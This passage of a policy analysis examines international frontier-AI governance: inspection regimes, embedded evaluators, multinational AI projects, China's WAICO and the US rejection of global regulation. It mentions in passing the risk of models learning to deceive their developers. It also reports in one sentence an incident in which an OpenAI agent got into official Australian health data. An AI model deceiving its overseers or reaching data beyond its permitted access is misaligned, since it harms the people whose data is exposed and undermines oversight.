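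Under its standard inspection agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle the details of inspection with the IAEA. An AI treaty could do the same, so negotiators could agree on the principle before working out every rule about access.

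Centrifuge plants for enriching uranium are the closest parallel to AI, because the design of a centrifuge is commercially valuable and would also help a state build a bomb. In 1983 six countries with centrifuge programmes agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice. The inspectors would follow agreed routes and look for signs that the operator was producing weapons-grade material, but would not study the machines.

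These methods work because an inspector can answer the main question without learning the secret. A chemical test can show that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing anything else about it. Similarly, an AI inspector could confirm that a training run stayed below a computing limit, or that the weights are on an isolated network, without seeing the training method. But to judge whether a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its developer, the inspector has to understand the method, so hiding it would also hide the evidence.

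AI secrets are also easier to put to use. A state that learns how a centrifuge works still faces years of engineering, whereas a rival with enough chips could try a new architecture almost at once. The nuclear system places most of its burden on states without the weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer. An AI treaty would have to begin with the United States and China. The chemical convention is the better political precedent because it binds them on the same terms as everyone else. Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a blog post that draws on the Uppsala centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection regimes.

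### What governments have asked for

In September 2026 a group of governments called for part of this system, in an appeal begun by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The appeal launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to a press release of 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). When the Dutch government published the text the next day, the total had reached 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

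The text, which also appears as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations. UN members should explore creating an international body to write standards, enable compliance checks, and convene governments when models reach certain levels of ability.

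The proposed institution would have a threshold and a form of referral, but the text gives it no power to pause development. The text also doesn't define "sufficient access", which could mean anything from a customer's account to the weights and training records. The signatories have therefore endorsed outside inspection without saying how much a developer would have to reveal.

The signatories include leaders or ministers from Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The US government rejects global governance of AI altogether. Without the United States and China, the signatories have little direct authority over frontier developers. They could, however, make testing a condition of access to their markets, as the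 European Union already does with some disclosure.

Some of the absent countries have since moved towards international cooperation on AI. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely, including on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

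France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration on 9 November. Ten companies also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google, Meta and xAI were not on the first list. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also accepted independent evaluation by third parties under the oversight of national authorities. This is fairly close to a confidential audit with a published summary. But the promise is voluntary, and how much they publish depends on who decides which findings are sensitive.

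### What the companies propose

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the day after the Dutch publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told it that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Companies can share such warnings without revealing how they train their models.

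Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to proposing inspection. According to Xinhua, he called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments. He also suggested common tests for misuse and loss of control, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Even this proposal would not necessarily give foreign inspectors access to training recipes, because a state can learn a great deal about a model's abilities from supervised tests.

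The companies' written plans deal mostly with American regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. Microsoft's plan dates from 2023.

| Company | What it would disclose | Outside audits | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The most extensive disclosures of the five; stolen weights reported within 15 days | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent | A new agency with power to test and block models |
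| OpenAI | A public safety framework and incident reports | Yes, as a requirement in every state's law | Not addressed; the existing federal testing centre would grow |
| Google | Certification by the developer to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual, by established audit firms | No discretionary government power to block |
| Microsoft | Advance notice of large training runs; annual transparency reports | Testing as part of a licence | A regulator that licenses models |
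| Meta | Partly trained models and technical staff made available to the US government | Not mentioned | Nobody; it rejects review before release |

Google's audits would at first check whether a developer followed its own stated process, so a developer with weak rules could pass by obeying them. Meta's offer is more surprising because it would show officials a partly trained model, which is among the most sensitive things a developer has. But Meta would show it only to the US government, and it argues that delaying a release by even a month could cause the country to lose its lead.

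Anthropic's plan goes furthest towards international oversight. It supports a global standards body that could control pauses or slowdowns in model releases. It also suggests talks with China about a treaty to slow AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. Nothing in the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues suggests that any of the five would give foreign inspectors a general right to read its research.

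The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed disclosure rules that cover more capability research than most of the companies' plans do. Under ARI (2026), developers would report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and would report any material change within four business days. An international inspector would want much the same report. Preparing it for an inspector would take developers little extra work, but sending it abroad would raise harder questions about loyalty and enforcement.

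### The nearest working arrangements

Government institutes already test models together. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn how to make their results comparable. Meta had already published the model's weights, so nobody had to disclose confidential information.

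The British and American institutes went further when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. Both companies are American, so the British institute's involvement shows that a frontier developer will sometimes give a foreign government agency confidential access to an unreleased model. However, the companies agreed voluntarily, the foreign government was a close ally of their own, and testing a model is much less intrusive than examining how a company made it.

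In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six embedded evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared the evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay publication.

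These terms address some of METR's complaints about its earlier Frontier Risk Report, for which it had to write narrow questions and then negotiate redactions for months. Someone with an employee's access can come across a problem without having thought to ask about it. Some of the earlier difficulty could return at OpenAI if the company draws the agreed scope narrowly. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, but it also has to keep the secrets of two direct competitors separate.

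An international inspectorate could adopt most of this arrangement, including the desk inside the company and the limit on redactions. It would have to add legal force, because both schemes are agreements between private organisations and give no government a right to see what the evaluators see. American constitutional limits on searches would affect how far a treaty could make such access compulsory.

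### Capture, workload and leaks

An inspector who spends months inside a company may begin to see problems the way its staff do, or hope to work there later. The same concern has come up in bank supervision. In 2013 Carmen Segarra sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, alleging that it had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs, which she had been assigned to examine. The New York Fed denied this and the courts threw out the suit, but the case started a long argument about whether examiners stationed inside banks become too deferential.

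Anthropic proposes assigning assessors at random so that a company can't pick a lenient one. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to accredit private auditors and let them compete, which might encourage better methods. Competition helps much less if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor can then win business by being lenient. Inspectors from several countries would probably be the best protection, since a Chinese official, for example, has little reason to please an American company. But the company would also suspect that official of spying more than it would other inspectors.

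The inspection workload looks manageable if the treaty covers only frontier developers. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre, or a little over two per facility. Sixty inspectors could keep a team of six at each of ten AI developers all year. The lowest proposed computing thresholds would cover far more developers, too many for this arrangement to work.

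Finding even 60 suitable people could be difficult, because developers would also like to hire anyone able to judge a frontier training run. One option is to have private auditors handle routine tests while public inspectors with security clearances concentrate on the most serious risks. Another is to attach a research laboratory to the inspectorate, which might attract scientists who would not want to spend their careers checking other people's work.

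The most serious objection to confidential disclosure is the risk of leaks. During the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could have helped to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, but they would also have had opportunities to spy, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests. Each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and AI negotiators would have to make the same kind of judgement.

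Supporters of inspection can reply that a company's own employees are a much larger risk. Thousands of them know its methods, and they change jobs, which is the main reason the AI Futures Project expects filtered transparency to leak. The best-known leak of centrifuge technology came from an insider, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor and took designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. A few inspectors add little to the number of people who could leak secrets. But an inspector from a rival state may have orders to collect them, which most employees do not, so counting people understates the danger.

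Technology could reduce the need to trust the inspector. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that would install special verification hardware in data centres and use a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to run calculations on confidential records without revealing them. The researchers think verifying compliance with rules for AI in data centres could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

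AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for such equipment, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major companies now. A shared data centre could show whether a training run stayed within a limit without either side learning the other's training method, but an auditor looking for unanticipated dangers would still have to examine the method itself.

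## Sharing among member states through joint projects and access rights

Some proposals would share some frontier AI technology, but only with countries that join an agreement. International inspectors, by contrast, would read a developer's research and leave it with the company. In a joint project, several governments would develop frontier AI together and share the results only among themselves. Under a system of access rights, countries without a frontier developer would receive some of the technology, either because they have a claim to it or in exchange for not building rival systems.

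### Four designs for a joint project

Supporters often call a joint project a "CERN for AI". Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because large accelerators cost too much for any one of them. Frontier AI is similarly expensive, but CERN publishes its findings, and scientists from rival countries work there together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier AI has too much military value for this kind of openness, and that a project including both the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

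Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, had earlier proposed a laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI worldwide. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want "bridge powers" to build frontier models together without either of the leading AI countries. Bridge powers are countries that have AI talent and computing power but too little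 of either to compete alone.

| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs, ideally led by the United States and China | The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and Western companies | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea; others can buy in, including China | Bridge powers, without the United States or China |
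| Voting | Not specified | The US government decides after consulting the others | By share of equity, with 52% for the United States | Left to the founders |
| Results | Signatories share the benefits; the laboratory vets research before releasing it | The United States has the most access; other members can use the models | The project owns the models and other intellectual property; investors share the profit | Members license the models and share research findings |
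| Existing companies | Must stop advanced development but may build narrow systems | Join as partners and make a profit | Build AGI under contract; can invest but not vote | Keep their own secrets and get cheap access to the models |
| Rival training runs | Worldwide ban above 10²⁴ operations | No ban, but the newest chips go to the partnership first | Members need permission above 10²⁷ operations | No ban |

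### What members would learn from each other

These projects would often give member states only limited access to their research. At the MAGIC laboratory, scientists would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those from countries that had signed the treaty.

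Hausenloy and colleagues would admit as many countries as possible to the ban on rival development but only a few to the most advanced research, because outsiders could misuse its results. For example, the laboratory might look for ways to get the same ability out of a smaller neural network, which would be easier to understand and control. Someone outside could apply that method to the largest network available and get a much more powerful system. Members without access to that research would receive products, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines and perhaps later including income from general-purpose systems.

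Belfield models the proposed AI partnership on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allied governments joined that programme in three tiers according to how much they paid, and their tier affected how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. The AI partnership could let people in member countries send requests to a model on its own machines. It could also give the model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt it for local use under supervision. Partners would probably hear about the timing, size and data of each training run, since a joint project is hard to run without sharing such details. But the data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

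Under Forethought's draft, no country would hold a complete copy of the weights. The project would encrypt them and give each founding member a part, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. Members would get profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. The draft does not list access to the research among these benefits. The project would need a two-thirds vote to release weights or pass its intellectual property to a company.

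The bridge-power plan comes closest to sharing research between states. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could exchange findings regularly, and they want the agreement to cover industrial secrets that members develop together, because frontier developers rely on secrecy much more than on patents. But this would cover only the partnership's own discoveries and would not oblige OpenAI or DeepSeek to disclose anything, so a new partnership would start with what its members already knew and what others had published.

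### Who would control a joint project

The United States would hold 52% of the votes in Forethought's project, enough to make all ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the system, when to deploy it and what limits to put on its values, would need two thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so they and the United States together would have 67%, just enough for a major decision. The draft reserves another 10% for countries that keep to the rules and offers the last 23% to new investors.

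Companies could buy some of that 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If they bought all of it and the treaty counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 67.5% and the United States could make major decisions alone as well. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a condition that would prevent this: major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty leaves that condition out, and the smaller founders would want it restored.

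Intelsat's history gives some reason to hope that a country with majority control would later give it up. The United States held about 61% of the votes in 1964, under an arrangement everyone understood to be interim. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped any one member's share at 40%. Forethought's treaty would also be interim, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in 1973 the Americans still needed foreign partners at the other end of every satellite link. A country with majority control of AGI might not need its partners, and would then have little reason to give up that control.

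Belfield expects the United States to reject any system in which it could lose a vote. Allies would have to rely on their ability to complain or withdraw, which would give them some influence because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and Britain and Canada have many skilled researchers. They could even threaten to start their own project. Belfield concedes that this threat is weak, since the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

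MAGIC would concentrate far more power in one institution than the other designs would, but the proposal doesn't specify who would vote on what the laboratory builds or who may use it. Those questions would probably dominate any negotiation between the American and Chinese governments.

### Companies and rival projects

The ban around MAGIC would cover training runs well below the frontier. Belfield estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested several months after the model's release. They would have cloud companies block training runs above the limit and would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. The limit would fall as methods improved. They set aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

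Belfield's partnership would reach a similar result more slowly by buying chips. After a successful pilot, it would be the first to buy from each new generation of chips, perhaps taking all of them. It would train its models on the chips and then resell them. Private companies could still train smaller models or build products on the shared ones. Belfield prefers this to nationalisation, which would mean either paying trillions for the companies or fighting them in court.

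Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a US-only government project on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and part of the case behind them has weakened. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost every company, so that the US government would welcome its allies' money. But Abecassis and colleagues report that American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The US government has a much stronger reason to want its allies' chip factories than their money.

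The Forethought paper is also tentative. It calls its plan unfinished and reports growing doubts about whether an international project is desirable, partly because companies may solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons, which would leave the project with less to do.

Money matters more to the bridge powers. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They note that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so ten countries can train one together for what each would pay to train its own. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, although Abecassis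 and colleagues warn that the figures are unreliable.

The partnership would still need American chips, and the US government could block their sale. It would also have to attract researchers. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for ten years, so it is weak evidence that those researchers would move.

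A cheaper alternative is to use open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only a few months. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's licence forbids most military uses. They add that governments will probably stop companies from releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. If so, countries that depended on free models would lose access when it mattered most.

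### China's position and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government presents access to AI as a matter of fairness between countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the body as offering training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called the proposal a response to developing countries' wish for help in closing the gap in digital technology and AI.

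Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement creates an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principles of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, adds wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective and lists the main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development.

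Neither account mentions a duty to disclose research, a right to inspect developers or a voting rule. As described, WAICO would spread products and standards, and a Chinese company could take part in all of its work without revealing how it trains its models.

The first signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) recorded seven more signatures on 31 July, including those of Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that there were 38 founding members by November and that China had become the first to approve the agreement. The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations.

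At the opening of the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping called WAICO an important milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His claim is about who should make the rules, and a country could help make them without having access to training recipes.

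### Three motives for sharing benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates three reasons for wider access that politicians tend to mix together in speeches.

One motive for sharing is economic growth in poorer countries. AI could improve health care, schools and farming there, but it could also replace the cheap labour many of them rely on to compete. Access is already unequal. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection.

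Another principle is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. A government that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI has to worry that the supplier will raise the price or cut off the service. The bridge powers share this worry, although they are much richer than most countries that appeal to the principle.

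The remaining motive is strategic. Countries that have the technology can offer it in exchange for safety commitments, diplomatic support or a larger share of a foreign market. Dennis and colleagues compare one version to the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which offered civilian nuclear technology alongside controls on weapons. Some researchers also hope that a guaranteed share of the benefits would persuade countries not to enter a race for more powerful AI.

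China appeals to growth and self-determination when it talks about the Global South, but WAICO could also serve Chinese strategic interests by making Chinese models and standards more common abroad. The United States does something similar on a small scale. Its export bank approved nearly $8 million in loans and other support for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

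### Sharing finished models or sharing research

These motives lead to different needs. A clinic in a poor country that wants help with diagnosis needs a cheap, reliable service in its own language, and would gain nothing from reading how a company designed its training run. A country that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers can make more use of the research, but only if it also has chips, data and engineers. Dennis and colleagues note that published training methods often have little practical effect because so few organisations can afford to use them.

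A rule that obliged American companies to share their methods with every country would therefore help the poorest countries least. China would probably gain the most, because it has more AI computing power than any country except the United States. Global inequality can be a reason to provide cheap access to finished models, or money for data centres and training, without being a reason to disclose algorithmic secrets.

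The difference matters even more when countries get access in exchange for restraint. A supplier can cut off a service if the other country breaks its promise, but it can't take back a training recipe. Forethought's draft relies on being able to withdraw benefits. It offers non-members a share of the profits and paid use of the project's models for as long as they don't do large training runs without permission. Countries that break the rules would lose all AI-related trade with the project.

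The receiving country takes the opposite risk. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could break its promise after others had come to rely on it, leaving them worse off than before. Sharing the weights of a finished model would be a reasonable compromise. The recipient could keep running and adapting the model whatever the supplier did later, but would not learn how to build the next one.

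### Why compulsory transfer failed for seabed mining

Governments have tried before to make companies share valuable technology with poorer countries. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an International Seabed Authority that would license private miners and run its own mining company, the Enterprise, on behalf of all countries.

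The Enterprise would have had no technology of its own, so the convention made technology transfer a condition of every mining licence. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, a licensed company had to supply what it used, on fair commercial terms. Developing countries that wanted to mine could claim the same right. The duty would have ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

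President Ronald Reagan made removing this duty one of his conditions for accepting the treaty, and the United States voted against the final text. Britain and West Germany refused to sign. These countries could wait because they had the companies and the money, and several industrial countries had passed their own laws to license seabed mining. Metal prices were also too low to make mining worthwhile, so waiting did them little harm.

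By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but nearly all were from developing countries. Most of the states that were supposed to finance the seabed authority and supply its technology had not joined. In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that cancelled the transfer duty. The Enterprise would now have to buy technology on the market or obtain it through joint ventures. If that failed, the authority could ask companies and their governments to help, with protection for intellectual property. Britain and Germany then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

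Developing countries won the duty because they had a majority in the negotiations, but they could not enforce it because the companies that owned the technology were in countries that stayed out of the treaty. An AI treaty would be in an even weaker position. The seabed authority could offer miners an internationally recognised right to a site outside any country's territory, whereas an AI company can train its models at home without anything from an international body. Access to foreign markets or chips would have to replace the mining licence as the incentive.

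### What survived in the Pandemic Agreement

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a pandemic in which rich countries had bought most of the early vaccines. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Many developing countries wanted to require manufacturers to share the knowledge needed to make vaccines. European governments with large drug industries insisted that sharing remain voluntary, arguing that companies would otherwise invest less in research.

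The final text of the pandemic agreement promotes technology transfer "as mutually agreed". Access Partnership's *WHO Members Finalise Draft Proposal for Pandemic Agreement* describes this as non-compulsory but open to varied interpretations. A footnote in the agreement narrows these by defining the phrase as willingly undertaken. Governments must encourage companies to share their knowledge and can attach conditions to public research money, but the agreement does not compel companies to share.

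Part of the difficulty was practical, because governments can let another firm use a patent, but a vaccine maker's employees also know many things that no patent describes. In early 2022 the South African company Afrigen used public information to copy Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help, but it had made only a small laboratory batch and was still far from having an approved product. Frontier AI would be harder to copy in this way because developers patent little of the knowledge that matters.

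The same agreement treats finished products differently. Manufacturers that join its system for sharing pathogens would sign contracts to offer the WHO about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they would get quick access to the samples and genetic data of new pathogens that they need to develop these products. Negotiators left the details to an annex and agreed not to open the treaty for signature until members had adopted the annex.

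This bargain had better prospects than the transfer duty because developing countries had something that the companies wanted. Belfield suggests that training data might give these countries similar leverage in AI, and that rich countries may also pay to prevent dangerous misuse of AI elsewhere. Countries can also bargain with restraint, but mainly if they could otherwise build a frontier model. Most members of WAICO could not, so a system that paid for restraint would offer them very little.

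## The case against compulsory sharing across borders

Most of these designs would need the US government to make American companies disclose research abroad, and the current administration refuses. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, also opposes the spread of frontier methods, but it wants companies in every country to stop developing them. It expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

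### The US government's position

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained the American position to the Security Council the next day. He said worries about control of AI did not justify halting work on it or setting up new international structures to restrain it, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He did not rule out dialogue, but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had made the same case in February at a summit in New Delhi, where he objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

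One of Kratsios's arguments is about accountability to voters. He told the other governments that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that those governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI have to weigh the risk of disaster against new medicines, jobs and military strength. If Congress gets the balance wrong, voters can replace its members and the new ones can repeal the law, but voters could not replace an international inspectorate that halted an American training run.

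A country must consent to a treaty and can usually withdraw from it. The United States has admitted foreign chemical weapons inspectors on that basis since 1997. People outside the United States also bear the risks of American AI, which is a harder problem for Kratsios. The Center on International Cooperation gives an example from the day he spoke, when Australians learned from their prime minister that one of OpenAI's agents had got into official health data. Australians have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI, but they can elect a government that makes disclosure a condition of doing business in Australia, as the European Union already does. Kratsios's principle seems to allow that, so it counts more against a global regulator than against sharing research with foreign governments.

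The argument from national advantage is stronger. An equal duty to disclose would disadvantage the leading country, because it has more to reveal. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China and can restrict chip exports, but it cannot control a training method once a Chinese company has learned it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also estimate that the transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If an American company made another discovery of that size, it could put the country years ahead, and a duty to share it would remove that lead.

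This is a good reason not to send training recipes to a rival, but a much weaker reason to withhold incident reports or safety test results, which reveal little about how a company builds its models. The US government appears to accept this distinction, since the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

American officials also distrust the bodies that would receive the research. An inspectorate with authority over both the United States and China would have Chinese staff or Chinese votes. ABC News reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised unnamed major powers at the Security Council for seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Chinese companies are behind American ones and release many of their models openly, so an American official could reasonably suspect that China wants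 global rules partly to narrow the gap.

The administration offers its allies American products and commercial partnerships instead of shared methods or a global regulator. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described this in June as "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said a country's sovereignty depended on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than on owning every part of the supply chain. The offer fits that goal badly, because researchers in allied countries will find it hard to contribute to the next breakthrough if American companies keep the current methods secret from them.

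### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a US law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would be shaping the rules for their own benefit. His reason, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A business that adapts dozens of small models for particular customers can't spread the cost of an audit over enormous sales, as a company with one family of models can.

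Sacks was attacking a plan for American law, but the argument would also apply to international inspection, which could add a second set of auditors and forms. It doesn't apply to a duty to publish, because the largest developers would lose the most and start-ups would get those developers' methods free.

Legislators can also exempt small companies. The three American state laws already impose their heaviest duties only on developers with large revenues. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A law that fully met Sacks's objection would not cover those models.

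Noah (2026) accepts part of the charge in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulating without leaving the solution to the companies seems a better response to the risk of capture than having no rules. Legislators who suspect companies of drafting rules to suit themselves have more reason to find out what the companies know.

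Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays when its product injures someone. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval system or for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Liability lets developers keep their secrets unless somebody sues, but it pays out only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. The injured person may also need evidence that only the developer has. The European Union combines liability with oversight. From 9 December 2026 its rules make software companies liable without proof of negligence and let courts order them to disclose evidence, while the AI Act continues to apply.

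### What companies exchange by choice

Opponents of compulsion can say that companies already share what matters for safety. The administration's main example is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

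Each company promises to police itself. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists strong internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. None of these steps requires a company to share anything with its competitors. The companies have gone further in arrangements of their own.

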